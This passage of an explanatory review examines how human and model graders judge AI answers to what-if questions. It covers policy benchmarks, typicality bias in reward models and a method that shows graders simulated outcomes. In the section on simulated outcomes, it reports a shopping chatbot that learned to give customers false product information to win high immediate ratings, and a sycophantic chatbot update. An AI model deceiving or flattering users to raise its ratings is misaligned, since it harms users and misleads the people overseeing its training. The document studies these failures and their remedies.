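The poster compares ways of combining the three people's forecasts. Including each person's earlier forecast along with the final one worked best, improving the score by 0.0066 over a simple average. Giving more weight to people whose teammates had confidence in them worsened the score by 0.0034. Differences this small may not matter in practice. The poster doesn't report the teams' overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the teams were good at what-if questions.

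Newer work scores AI models in a similar way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and give probabilities for later events. To test a what-if question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a country's treasury, and run the copy forward. They score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

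The result of a single altered game still depends partly on luck. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same starting position many times with different random events, which would show roughly how probable an outcome was. If war breaks out in 40 of 100 runs, an estimate of 40 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.24, and an estimate of 70 percent gets 0.33. Nobody can have this kind of evidence about Lehman Brothers or the missile crisis.

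The people in the poster study knew how the original game had gone, as graders of what-if answers usually do. The models in *ForecastBench-Sim* get no information from after turn 60, so their task tests causal prediction without hindsight. A researcher could measure hindsight bias by showing the original ending to only some forecasters, then comparing both groups' what-if forecasts with the results of many altered runs.

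Such an experiment would not show whether people who do well in a game also judge real history well. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that they do. Lee and colleagues also warn that their simulated worlds are simplified and that opponents who follow fixed rules may not represent human opponents well.

### Testing historians on unopened archives

Experts can also test their judgment on real history by making predictions about documents they have not seen. Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) call these predictions retrodictions in *Predicting the Past*, and argue that historians already make them without saying so. For example, one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940, but records from both countries later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

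Historians could instead publish explicit predictions with levels of confidence, either at the end of an article or in a report that they register before visiting an archive. Other scholars could look for predictions in old books and check them against later discoveries. The most ambitious proposal is a retrodiction tournament, in which organisers would collect recently released documents, describe the context of each one to participants and ask them to predict its contents. Because the organisers would already have the answers, they could score many people on many questions at once. Historians with opposing theories could agree beforehand which findings would count for each side, which would make it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result.

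Gill and colleagues report no tournament results, so nobody yet knows whether historians would do well or whether foxes would again outperform hedgehogs. The method works only where new evidence is likely to appear. Britain's National Archives withholds many government documents for 20 years, so researchers know roughly when to expect them. But wars have destroyed other records, and some officials wrote little down.

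Historians who record a prediction before opening a file cannot claim afterwards that they expected whatever it contained. This protects them less against hindsight about the larger event. A historian predicting the contents of a Soviet memo from October 1962 still knows that the Cuban Missile Crisis ended peacefully, and may expect the memo to sound calmer than it does.

Gill and colleagues distinguish retrodiction from counterfactual reasoning, because retrodiction concerns what actually happened. Suppose historians thought there was a 50 percent chance that Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion. An expert puts the chance of nuclear use after an invasion at 60 percent if the commanders had permission and 10 percent if they did not, which gives an overall estimate of 35 percent. If a newly opened file shows that they had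 permission, the estimate should rise to 60 percent.

The file would settle whether the commanders had permission, but it would not test the 60 percent figure, because no invasion took place to show what they would have done. Further documents might describe their orders, training and state of mind, and each could justify a better estimate. An expert who had correctly predicted what all these files contained would deserve more trust about the invasion than one who had not.

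It is uncertain how much more trust is warranted, because knowing what happened and knowing what would have happened may be different skills. The poster by Widmer and colleagues contains a small hint that they are. Giving more weight to team members who had been more accurate about the factual outcome did not improve the teams' what-if forecasts. The score worsened by 0.0019, which is too small to show that the weighting did harm, but it does not support the idea that people who are more accurate about what happened are also more accurate about what would have happened.

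## Forty policy questions: when the accurate answer surprises the grader

Some what-if questions are easier to check than how Soviet commanders in Cuba would have responded to an invasion. If an authority changes a rule in some places but not in others, researchers can compare the two and estimate what would have happened without the change. A grader could look up the answers, but one who relies on personal belief will sometimes mark the accurate answer wrong.

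### Three annotators and four models

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 policies from 11 countries, such as Australia's gun buyback and the expansion of Medicaid in Oregon. Economists or social scientists had estimated each policy's effects in at least one peer-reviewed study with a credible way of separating cause from coincidence, such as a randomised trial. The studies also had to be prominent enough that language models' training data probably covered them.

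Twenty-six of the questions ask what would have happened to some outcome if the policy had not been implemented. The possible answers are that the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly. The other 14 state a hypothesis, for example that a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, and ask for a yes or no answer.

Three annotators predicted the effects of policies by answering all 40 questions without seeing the results. This task did not involve grading AI answers. An economist got 26 right, and a statistician and a medical specialist got 25 each. The economist claimed the greatest familiarity with the field (5 out of 5, against 2 for the medical specialist) but got only one more question right.

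In May 2026, four language models answered the same forty questions. Each model answered every question ten times in each of five wordings, which made 8,000 answers.

| Questions | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 67.6% | 74.7% | 79.8% | 96.3% |
| The 26 directional ones | 51.7% | 61.7% | 69.6% | 94.3% |
| The 8 directional ones with a counter-intuitive answer | 43.2% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 94.5% |

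The weakest model did slightly better than the annotators, and the strongest made very few mistakes. The models may have recalled the published results rather than worked them out. That matters for a test of reasoning, but a recalled answer is just as accurate for the user, and a grader should accept it.

People with relevant training can do far better on other kinds of counterfactual question. Two doctoral students in causal inference averaged 97.75 percent correct on 200 questions for *CounterBench* (2025), whose questions spell out the causal rules. The students had practice examples and detailed guidelines, and the questions contained all the information they needed. In contrast, a grader can't work out how parents in Haifa responded to a fine through careful reasoning alone.

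### The fine that made parents later

The daycare case was among the hardest for the models, which got it right only 39 percent of the time. It comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. The parents' contract did not mention any consequence for lateness. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine.

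The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

If the six centres had followed the same course as the other four, they would have had about 7 late pickups a week instead of 16. The accurate answer is therefore that there would have been fewer late pickups without the fine, though most people would expect the opposite.

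Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared losing their place. The fine then led them to believe that a small payment was the worst they faced. Lateness rose over several weeks, as if parents were testing this, and it stayed high after the fine ended because they still had no reason to fear anything worse. A fine can also make lateness feel like a service parents pay for instead of a favour they should not abuse. Gneezy and Rustichini do not think every fine works this way and expect that a very large one would stop parents from coming late.

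The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage that Econlib quotes, used the study as an example of the "sexy" findings that behavioural economists accept too easily. Partly in response to his suggestions, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Late pickups rose again under a 10-shekel fine and did not fall when it ended. However, the same two researchers ran both studies. In a later survey experiment by others, people who imagined being the parents expected a fine to make them more punctual. The survey may show only what people believe about fines, but a grader would rely on that belief.

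The evidence supports a narrow claim about a small fine in centres that had never stated a penalty. An AI answer that said fines do not work would go well beyond that evidence. But a grader who is sure that fines deter people would probably mark down both that answer and one that kept to the narrow claim.

### Marking by belief

Suppose a grader has the same beliefs as one of the annotators who got 25 of the 40 questions right, and accepts an AI answer only if it matches those beliefs. The grader will mark a perfectly accurate model wrong on 15 questions, and will give full marks to a model that repeats the grader's beliefs, even though 15 of its answers are wrong.

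Better models could then score lower than worse ones. GPT-5.2 averaged about 38.5 correct answers out of 40, so this grader would accept between 23.5 and 26.5 of its answers, depending on which questions it got wrong. GPT-4.1 averaged 27 correct answers and 13 wrong. The grader would accept 38 of its answers if all 13 errors matched the grader's own, but only 12 if they were all on questions the grader had right. The weaker model's score would depend almost entirely on whether its errors matched the grader's, which is quite likely when both sets of answers follow the same intuition.

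Adding graders would improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others. If each of three graders independently has a 63 percent chance of being right, at least two of them will be right about 69 percent of the time. But if a finding surprises most people and each grader has only a 30 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only 22 percent of the time. A company that settled disagreements by majority vote would therefore reject the accurate answer to the daycare question more often than a single grader would.

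An answer can persuade real graders, so they do not judge purely by what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they became more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people had worked with a language model. The results fit a simple strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise go along with the model.

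This kind of deference would help an accurate model wherever the grader has no firm opinion. If the grader deferred on 5 of the 15 disputed questions, the accurate model's score would rise from 25 to 30, but the model that repeated the grader's beliefs would still score 40. A grader who feels certain that fines reduce lateness will not think they need the model's help with the daycare question.

Expectations about the model itself can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Changes in their ratings of the model were related to whether they thought it had met their expectations, but had no clear relation to the quality of the work they produced with it. The ratings and the judgments about expectations overlap,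 since someone who likes a model will readily say that it met expectations. The tasks were also creative, such as inventing funny acronyms, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people grade factual claims.

### Were the surprising cases harder?

On the directional questions, the models averaged 68.2 percent correct when the answer was obvious and 69.0 percent when it was counter-intuitive. These averages give little support to his argument that models fail when the true effect of a policy contradicts intuition.

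A difference between the obvious and counter-intuitive cases does appear when the prompt asks the models to think step by step. Compared with a plain question, this prompt raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points in the obvious cases and by 13.8 points in the counter-intuitive ones. The published averages imply that the models then got at least 96 percent of the obvious cases right, compared with 84 percent of the counter-intuitive ones. The overall figures hide this gap because two other prompts lowered accuracy more on the remaining questions than on the counter-intuitive ones. One told the models that they were experienced econometricians, and the other mentioned analysts who thought that the policy had made no difference.

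The paper also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because differences between cases made up about two thirds of the variation its regression left unexplained. But the regression had already accounted for whether a case was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. The remaining differences are between cases with the same label, so they cannot be evidence that the label matters.

The labels are uncertain as well. The paper's only author decided which findings were counter-intuitive. Agreement among the three annotators was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only eight directional cases are labeled counter-intuitive. They include the two hardest questions, but one of these is about the effect of laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which researchers still dispute.

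Some of the errors may come from the wording. Lateness stayed roughly level in the daycare centres without a fine, so a reader could reasonably answer that lateness would not have changed significantly without the fine. The answer key has "decrease" because it compares the imagined outcome with what happened under the fine, not with the weeks before it. A model can also overlook the word "not" and give the direction of the policy's effect. When the right answer was "increase", 72 percent of the models' errors were "decrease". The paper takes this as a sign of mistaken intuition, but misreading the question would produce the same reversal and would also explain why the models did so poorly on the obvious cases.

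The total scores are harder to interpret because "no" is the right answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions, and "no significant change" is never the right answer to a directional one. Someone who doubted every claim would get all the yes-or-no questions right and all the directional ones wrong. The models' 98.7 percent accuracy on the yes-or-no questions may therefore partly reflect a habit of answering cautiously.

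Correctly predicting the direction of an effect is only part of a good answer. *EconCausal* (2025), a larger benchmark built from economics papers, warns that a model can predict the sign of an effect without understanding the finding. The benchmark also has a label for mixed effects, which suits policies that help some groups and harm others. A user who asks about the daycare fine probably wants to know how much lateness would have differed, and why.

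These problems weaken the claim about how models reason more than the calculation about graders, which requires only that graders hold some false beliefs. But the figure of 25 out of 40 comes from a set in which more than half the questions are labeled counter-intuitive, and everyday what-if questions probably have surprising answers less often. A grader with correct beliefs about 36 of 40 ordinary questions would accept 36 answers from a perfectly accurate model. The model that echoed the grader would still score higher, but by 4 answers instead of 15.

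### A preference for familiar wording

Graders may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text over equally good but less familiar text. They connect it to older findings in psychology that people more readily believe and like what is easy to process.

To measure how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues use a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on graders' choices. The more probable the base model finds an answer, the more typical the answer is. They then write the reward for an answer y to a question x as

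r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and ε is noise. The weight α sets how much typicality counts. If α is zero, graders reward only quality.

If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model, the best policy gives each answer a probability

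π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

Without typicality bias, the exponent on the base model's probability is 1. Any positive α raises the exponent, so answers that were already common become even more common. The effect is strongest when several answers are about equally good.

Suppose the accurate answer to a what-if question is better than the intuitive one by 1 unit of true quality, but the base model assigns the intuitive answer ten times the probability. Typicality then raises the intuitive answer's reward by α × ln 10, or 2.30α, relative to the accurate answer's. The intuitive answer gets the higher reward once α exceeds 1/ln 10, about 0.43.

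The trained model can change its answer before the ranking changes. The table assumes that these are the only two answers and that β is 0.1.

| α | Accurate answer's lead in reward | How often the trained model gives the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 95.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 2.2% |

At α = 0.4, the accurate answer still earns 0.08 more reward, but the model gives it less than a fifth of the time. The penalty pulls the model towards the base model, which would choose the intuitive answer ten times out of eleven, and the difference in reward is too small to overcome this. With these numbers, the two answers are equally likely when α is about 0.33.

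### How large is the weight on typicality?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When they analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness ratings, and adjusted for the difference in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49. The preference for typical text therefore extends to pairs that differ in correctness.

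All four estimates are above 0.43, but they are not on the same scale as the example, which uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If two answers are each 100 tokens long and one is ten times as probable as the other, their averages differ by only 0.023. With α at 0.57, this adds 0.013 to the reward of the more probable answer, far too little to make up for 1 unit of quality. The two measures are the same only for single-token answers, such as "increase", and the raters were judging longer responses.

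The more typical answer would need an average lead of about 1.75 per token to outweigh 1 unit of quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a study of model judges, paired short stories differed by 0.30 to 0.45 on average. With a gap of 0.4, the more typical of two equally good answers would win about 56 percent of the time. On this evidence, typicality is likely to decide close contests between what-if answers, but a typical answer is unlikely to beat one that graders recognise as clearly better.

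The last condition matters because the correctness ratings in the dataset are also human judgments. A rater who believes that fines deter lateness would give the accurate daycare answer a low rating for correctness, and α measures only the preference for familiar text that remains after accounting for that rating. A mistaken belief and a preference for familiar text could therefore separately count against the same answer.

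They can differ, though. The daycare study is famous, so a base model may assign a fairly high probability to its surprising result. An intuitive claim can also be phrased in unfamiliar words, and graders may find a story that undoes an unusual event appealing because of the exceptionality effect, however it is phrased.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other sets of preference data. Between 52 and 62 percent of the time, the preferred answer was the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Those comparisons did not control for quality, so part of the tendency may arise because better answers are often more predictable. In one of the four sets, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

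Like other biases that graders share, this one does not disappear with more data, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Trained models also give predictable answers for reasons other than their graders. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 models through three courses of training and found that the same method affected the variety of their answers differently depending on the data. Some variety can be lost while a model is still learning to imitate example answers, before anyone compares the model's own answers.

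### Do model judges learn the same taste?

Developers increasingly use language models as graders. If the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable, it might also teach the model to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They took the model at each stage of training, from base model to finished assistant, and had it write short stories and then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

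Training made the models' stories more predictable. As measured by a base model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. But when the trained models judged which story was better, no model's estimated preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as 1 percentage point, though the data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

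So a model judge does not automatically acquire the preferences that shaped its own writing. However, this result concerns change during training, and a base model may already favour predictable text. OLMo-2's base model slightly favoured it, by 2 or 3 points for an average pair. The judges were also small, at 7 billion parameters each, and they compared fiction. None could reliably detect when a story had been written for a different prompt, which suggests that they would also be poor at judging whether an answer addresses the right antecedent.

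The finding also does not cover reward models. The judges in this experiment were OLMo-2 and Zephyr models, which their developers had trained to write answers, first from examples and later also from ranked pairs, rather than to serve as reward models. A reward model is trained to predict graders' choices, so it should reproduce their preference for familiar text to the extent that the data show it.

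### What experiments on graders have covered

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI responses to what-if questions with known answers and measured whether they preferred intuitive responses to accurate ones. Several recent studies come close in some respects.

People have graded AI-written counterfactuals, but in other senses of the word. In *iFlip* (2026), three participants rated news texts that had been altered to show what would have changed a classifier's decision. They scored how well each version explained the decision and how practical the change was. *Deriving Strategic Market Insights with Large Language Models* (2025) compared human annotators' evaluations of 500 AI-written variations on financial headlines with those of a model judge to see whether they agreed. Such agreement could come from a shared bias, as it could among the anaesthesiologists who reviewed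 malpractice files.

Other studies use the right kind of question but no human graders. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), models score other models' answers to open what-if questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests hindsight in 90 situations, each with two possible outcomes. It compares a language model's estimates before and after the model is given an outcome, with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside. This design is close to Fischhoff's and could reveal a bias in model judges, but it cannot show how people grade.

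The missing experiment could use the 40 policy questions. Graders would choose between an accurate answer and an intuitive one of similar length and fluency, and would say in a separate question what they had believed about the policy. Half could give their own prediction before choosing and half afterwards, in case committing to a prediction makes people more stubborn. The share of graders who chose the accurate answer against their own belief would show how far real graders differ from the grader assumed in the calculation, who never changes their mind.

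## Showing graders simulated outcomes before they rate AI advice

People who grade an AI system's advice about the future rate it as soon as they have read it. Unlike people who grade answers about the past, who usually know how events ended, they have to guess how well the advice will work, and the advice itself can influence their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, proposes having a model simulate an outcome and showing it to graders before they rate the advice.

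OpenAI met a version of the problem in ChatGPT. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model too eager to please, to the point of urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Simulating long-term results avoids the wait for real ones, and it avoids letting people follow bad advice in order to gather data, which would be hard to justify.

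### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of three products or nothing. A world model, which predicts what follows from an action, generates the result, for example that the new television lacks 8K. The grader judges the service only after seeing this result. The grader does this for two shops and picks the better one. These choices form the preference data.

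The customer's utility, U, is the sum of the rewards r that follow the conversation, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the customer acts on z. Then

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's belief b(s | z)

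hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's belief P(s | w),

where w is the information that the world model has. The two formulas differ only in whose belief about the world they use. The chatbot's words change z and therefore b, but they cannot change P if developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. None of the three televisions has 8K, but the chatbot makes the customer 95 percent sure that one does, and the customer buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is −1 if the world model represents the product accurately. An honest chatbot would have led the customer to buy nothing, with a value of 0 on both measures. The false answer therefore gets a higher rating than the honest one if rated immediately,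 but a lower rating if rated after the result is shown. The chatbot can still change the hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, but persuading the customer to buy an unsuitable television lowers its score.

### Results in a simulated shop and with 200 people

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the results and graded the service. No human graded any of the training data, which consisted of 10,000 comparisons for each chatbot.

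Every product had a price and eight features. The chatbot knew most of the features, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 1 for buying a product with the required feature, −1 for buying one without it and 0 for buying nothing. If the customer also wanted a low price, the utility of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who wanted a cheap 8K television and paid $1,860 when the cheapest one was $1,438 would get 0.77.

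The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains a reward model first, and DPO learns directly from the graders' choices.

| Training method | When the grader chose | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
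| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, but the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. Showing graders simulated outcomes raised utility slightly above zero.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues report that the method also worked better than immediate feedback for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Both settings have the same structure as the shop, with ten cuisines or ten subjects and eight features for each, such as the freshness of the pasta or the instructor's background. The result therefore doesn't depend on televisions and laptops, but these settings don't test a very different kind of advice.

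The study with people used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with each kind of feedback. In one of ten shopping scenarios, each of 200 Americans asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which served as the measure of regret.

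| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the result, although one gave false information in 80 percent of the scenarios and the other in none. The chatbots' answers came from a set generated in advance for the ten scenarios, so the findings are less certain than one might expect with 200 participants.

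A separate check compared the simulated grader with people. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74 percent of the time would still match all ten majorities in about one such test in 20.

### Why one result was informative

Baron and Hershey wrote that judging a decision by its result is most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive. The shopping chatbot had information the customer lacked about whether the television had 8K, and training on immediate ratings had given it an incentive to mislead. The simulated result revealed a fact that the chatbot could have stated from the start, so people who lowered their ratings after learning it were correcting a mistake. Luck also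 played little part, because whether the television had 8K was settled before the chatbot gave its advice, whereas a well-chosen operation can still fail.

Even in the shop, a customer who sees only the result of the chosen purchase can miss bad advice. In one case that Liang and colleagues describe as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with simulated results presented the $950 model as the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. The customer would have had to learn about the other dishwasher to know that the advice had cost $180. Liang and colleagues also tested a version called oracle hindsight, in which the grader sees the full information, and it aligned satisfaction with utility.

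### When luck decides the result

Suppose option A succeeds 90 percent of the time and option B 80 percent, and a grader sees one independent result for each. B succeeds while A fails in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent of comparisons, and A succeeds while B fails in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent. In the remaining 74 percent, the results are the same. A grader who favors whichever option succeeded will therefore rank the options wrongly in 8 of every 26 comparisons where the results differ, or about 31 percent.

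Averaging corrects this slowly. With ten results for each option, the wrong one still leads in about 21 percent of decisive comparisons, and with 100 results in about 2 percent. Simulating further into the future does not average out luck. Liang and colleagues prove that a longer simulation brings graders' choices closer to those of someone who sees every later consequence, but that person would also see only one course of events, which luck would still affect.

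Knowing the odds does not reliably protect graders from outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found that people rate the same operation lower when the patient dies. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, shows the same effect. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death.

Language models can also give too much weight to one result, which matters here because a language model did the grading. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models with records of invented tasks that an agent could do with either of two tools. A model first wrote a lesson from a run in which the more reliable tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6 percent of the time,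 compared with 0.4 percent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was clear in six of the models, but below 10 percentage points in the five Claude and GPT models. The rate fell to 3.1 percent when the instruction for writing the lesson was neutral and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. These models were choosing tools, so applying the result to grading is an inference.

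Luck does less harm in training when the outcome is simulated separately for each comparison. A grader who prefers whichever option succeeded, and picks at random when the results match, will choose A in 55 percent of comparisons. A reward model trained on many such choices will correctly score A higher, though only by 0.2 points. Luck averages out this way only if the results are independent. Everyone who grades an answer about Lehman Brothers knows about the same collapse, so adding graders does not reduce the effect of luck.

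Even independent results can mislead if graders record only which option did better. Suppose travel insurance costs $50, and an uninsured traveller has a 2 percent chance of losing $5,000. Going without insurance costs $100 on average, so buying it is the better advice. But nothing goes wrong on 98 of every 100 simulated trips, and on those trips skipping insurance looks better. A reward model trained on these choices would strongly favour skipping it, however many trips the developers simulated. To prevent this, the developers would have to average the costs over many trips before asking graders to compare the options.

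### What-if answers have no later result

The customer with the $950 dishwasher might ask, "Would I have done better with another model?" The customer can answer this counterfactual question from the shop's catalogue, because the $770 dishwasher has the same price and racks whether or not anyone buys it. But nobody can look up how Lehman would have fared with a loan, and later events won't reveal it. A grader can see only what happened or a simulation of the alternative.

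Showing graders the actual outcome causes hindsight bias and adds nothing for those who already know it. In the shopping experiment, the outcome followed from the advice being graded, so an unsuitable television could show that the advice was bad. Lehman's collapse came before the AI system's answer and does not depend on it, so graders cannot use the collapse to judge whether the answer was good.

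A simulation of the alternative is at least relevant to the question, but showing graders only one would reward overconfidence. In the earlier example of the company whose spring launch failed, the evidence gives an autumn launch a 40 percent chance of failing. One answer puts that chance at 40 percent and another at 5 percent. A grader who sees one simulated autumn launch has a 60 percent chance of seeing it succeed, which would make the 5 percent answer look closer. That answer would therefore win 60 percent of comparisons, although its average Brier score is worse (0.36 against 0.24). Running a new simulation for each grader would not change this. The developers would have to run many simulations and show the grader that the launch failed in about 40 of every 100. The grader could then compare each answer with that figure and would have no use for a vivid account of any one simulated autumn.

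The figure would still depend on the simulator. A language model asked to simulate 2008 with a loan has been trained on accounts of what happened without one. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether instructions could make models forecast past events without using information about the outcomes. The models' reasoning often appeared to respect the imposed date, but their forecasts still reflected later information. A simulator with the same weakness might be biased towards the collapse that really occurred, and its reasoning might not reveal the bias.

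An alternative history also requires simulated people, such as lenders deciding whether to trust a rescued bank, and models simulate people unevenly. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing students with a particular misconception tended to abandon it after feedback, even if the feedback did not address it. A simulated lender who gave up a mistaken fear this easily would make a rescue look too promising. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users with five real AI researchers and found that the simulation recovered the exact preference behind a researcher's correction about two thirds of the time.

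Developers can find such errors when they have real behaviour to compare with the simulation. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method in which a model judge compares a simulated conversation with the real one, notes the differences and uses them to improve the simulated user. Nobody can make this comparison for how Lehman's lenders would have acted after a loan, because they never faced that decision.

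### How far an imperfect world model can help

Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to manipulate errors in the simulated outcomes, because those errors do not depend on what it says. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot trained with PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The researchers also expect the method to improve as world models become more capable.

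The reply is a good answer to the problem it addresses. A chatbot has less incentive to lie about a television when it cannot raise its score by inflating the customer's hopes, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. The experiment supports this for simulator errors as large as those a 7-billion-parameter model makes in a simple shop setting.

For what-if answers, however, a simulator's error can do harm without any manipulation. Suppose a simulator gives an autumn launch a 70 percent chance of failing when the evidence supports 40 percent. Graders who rely on it will prefer an answer of 70 percent, and the chatbot will learn to give that answer even though it cannot influence the error. Running more simulations would make the simulator's estimate more precise but would not correct it.

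Simulating outcomes with the AI system's own world model makes this harder to notice. If that model implies that Lehman was doomed, the system will both write that answer and simulate a collapse after the loan, so the simulation will seem to confirm the answer. In the shop example, the product's listed features could show that the chatbot and the simulator were both wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also assumed that people accurately judge the rewards they have received so far. That is reasonable for someone who has just unpacked a television without 8K, but someone grading a what-if answer has received no reward from the alternative.

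Graders can still use real results if the user acts on the answer. A company told that autumn would have been better may launch its next product in autumn, and records from many such companies would show how often autumn launches fail. Graders could check the 40 percent estimate against those records, provided that the later products and markets resembled those of the failed spring launch.

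## Rubrics and model judges for what-if answers

When a grader gives a what-if answer a single overall mark, nobody can tell how much of the mark is for sound reasoning and how much is for agreeing with the grader's beliefs. A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria, such as whether the answer keeps to the what-if premise and whether it explains how one event would have led to another. A model judge can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers. But bias can still enter through the person who writes the rubric or through the judge, which has often learned from its training data how events turned out.

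### One answer, two scores

*The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions with no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The researchers collected 611 candidates from websites including Quora and AlternateHistory, rejected almost two thirds of them, and wrote a rubric for each of the rest. The final set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that combine the two.

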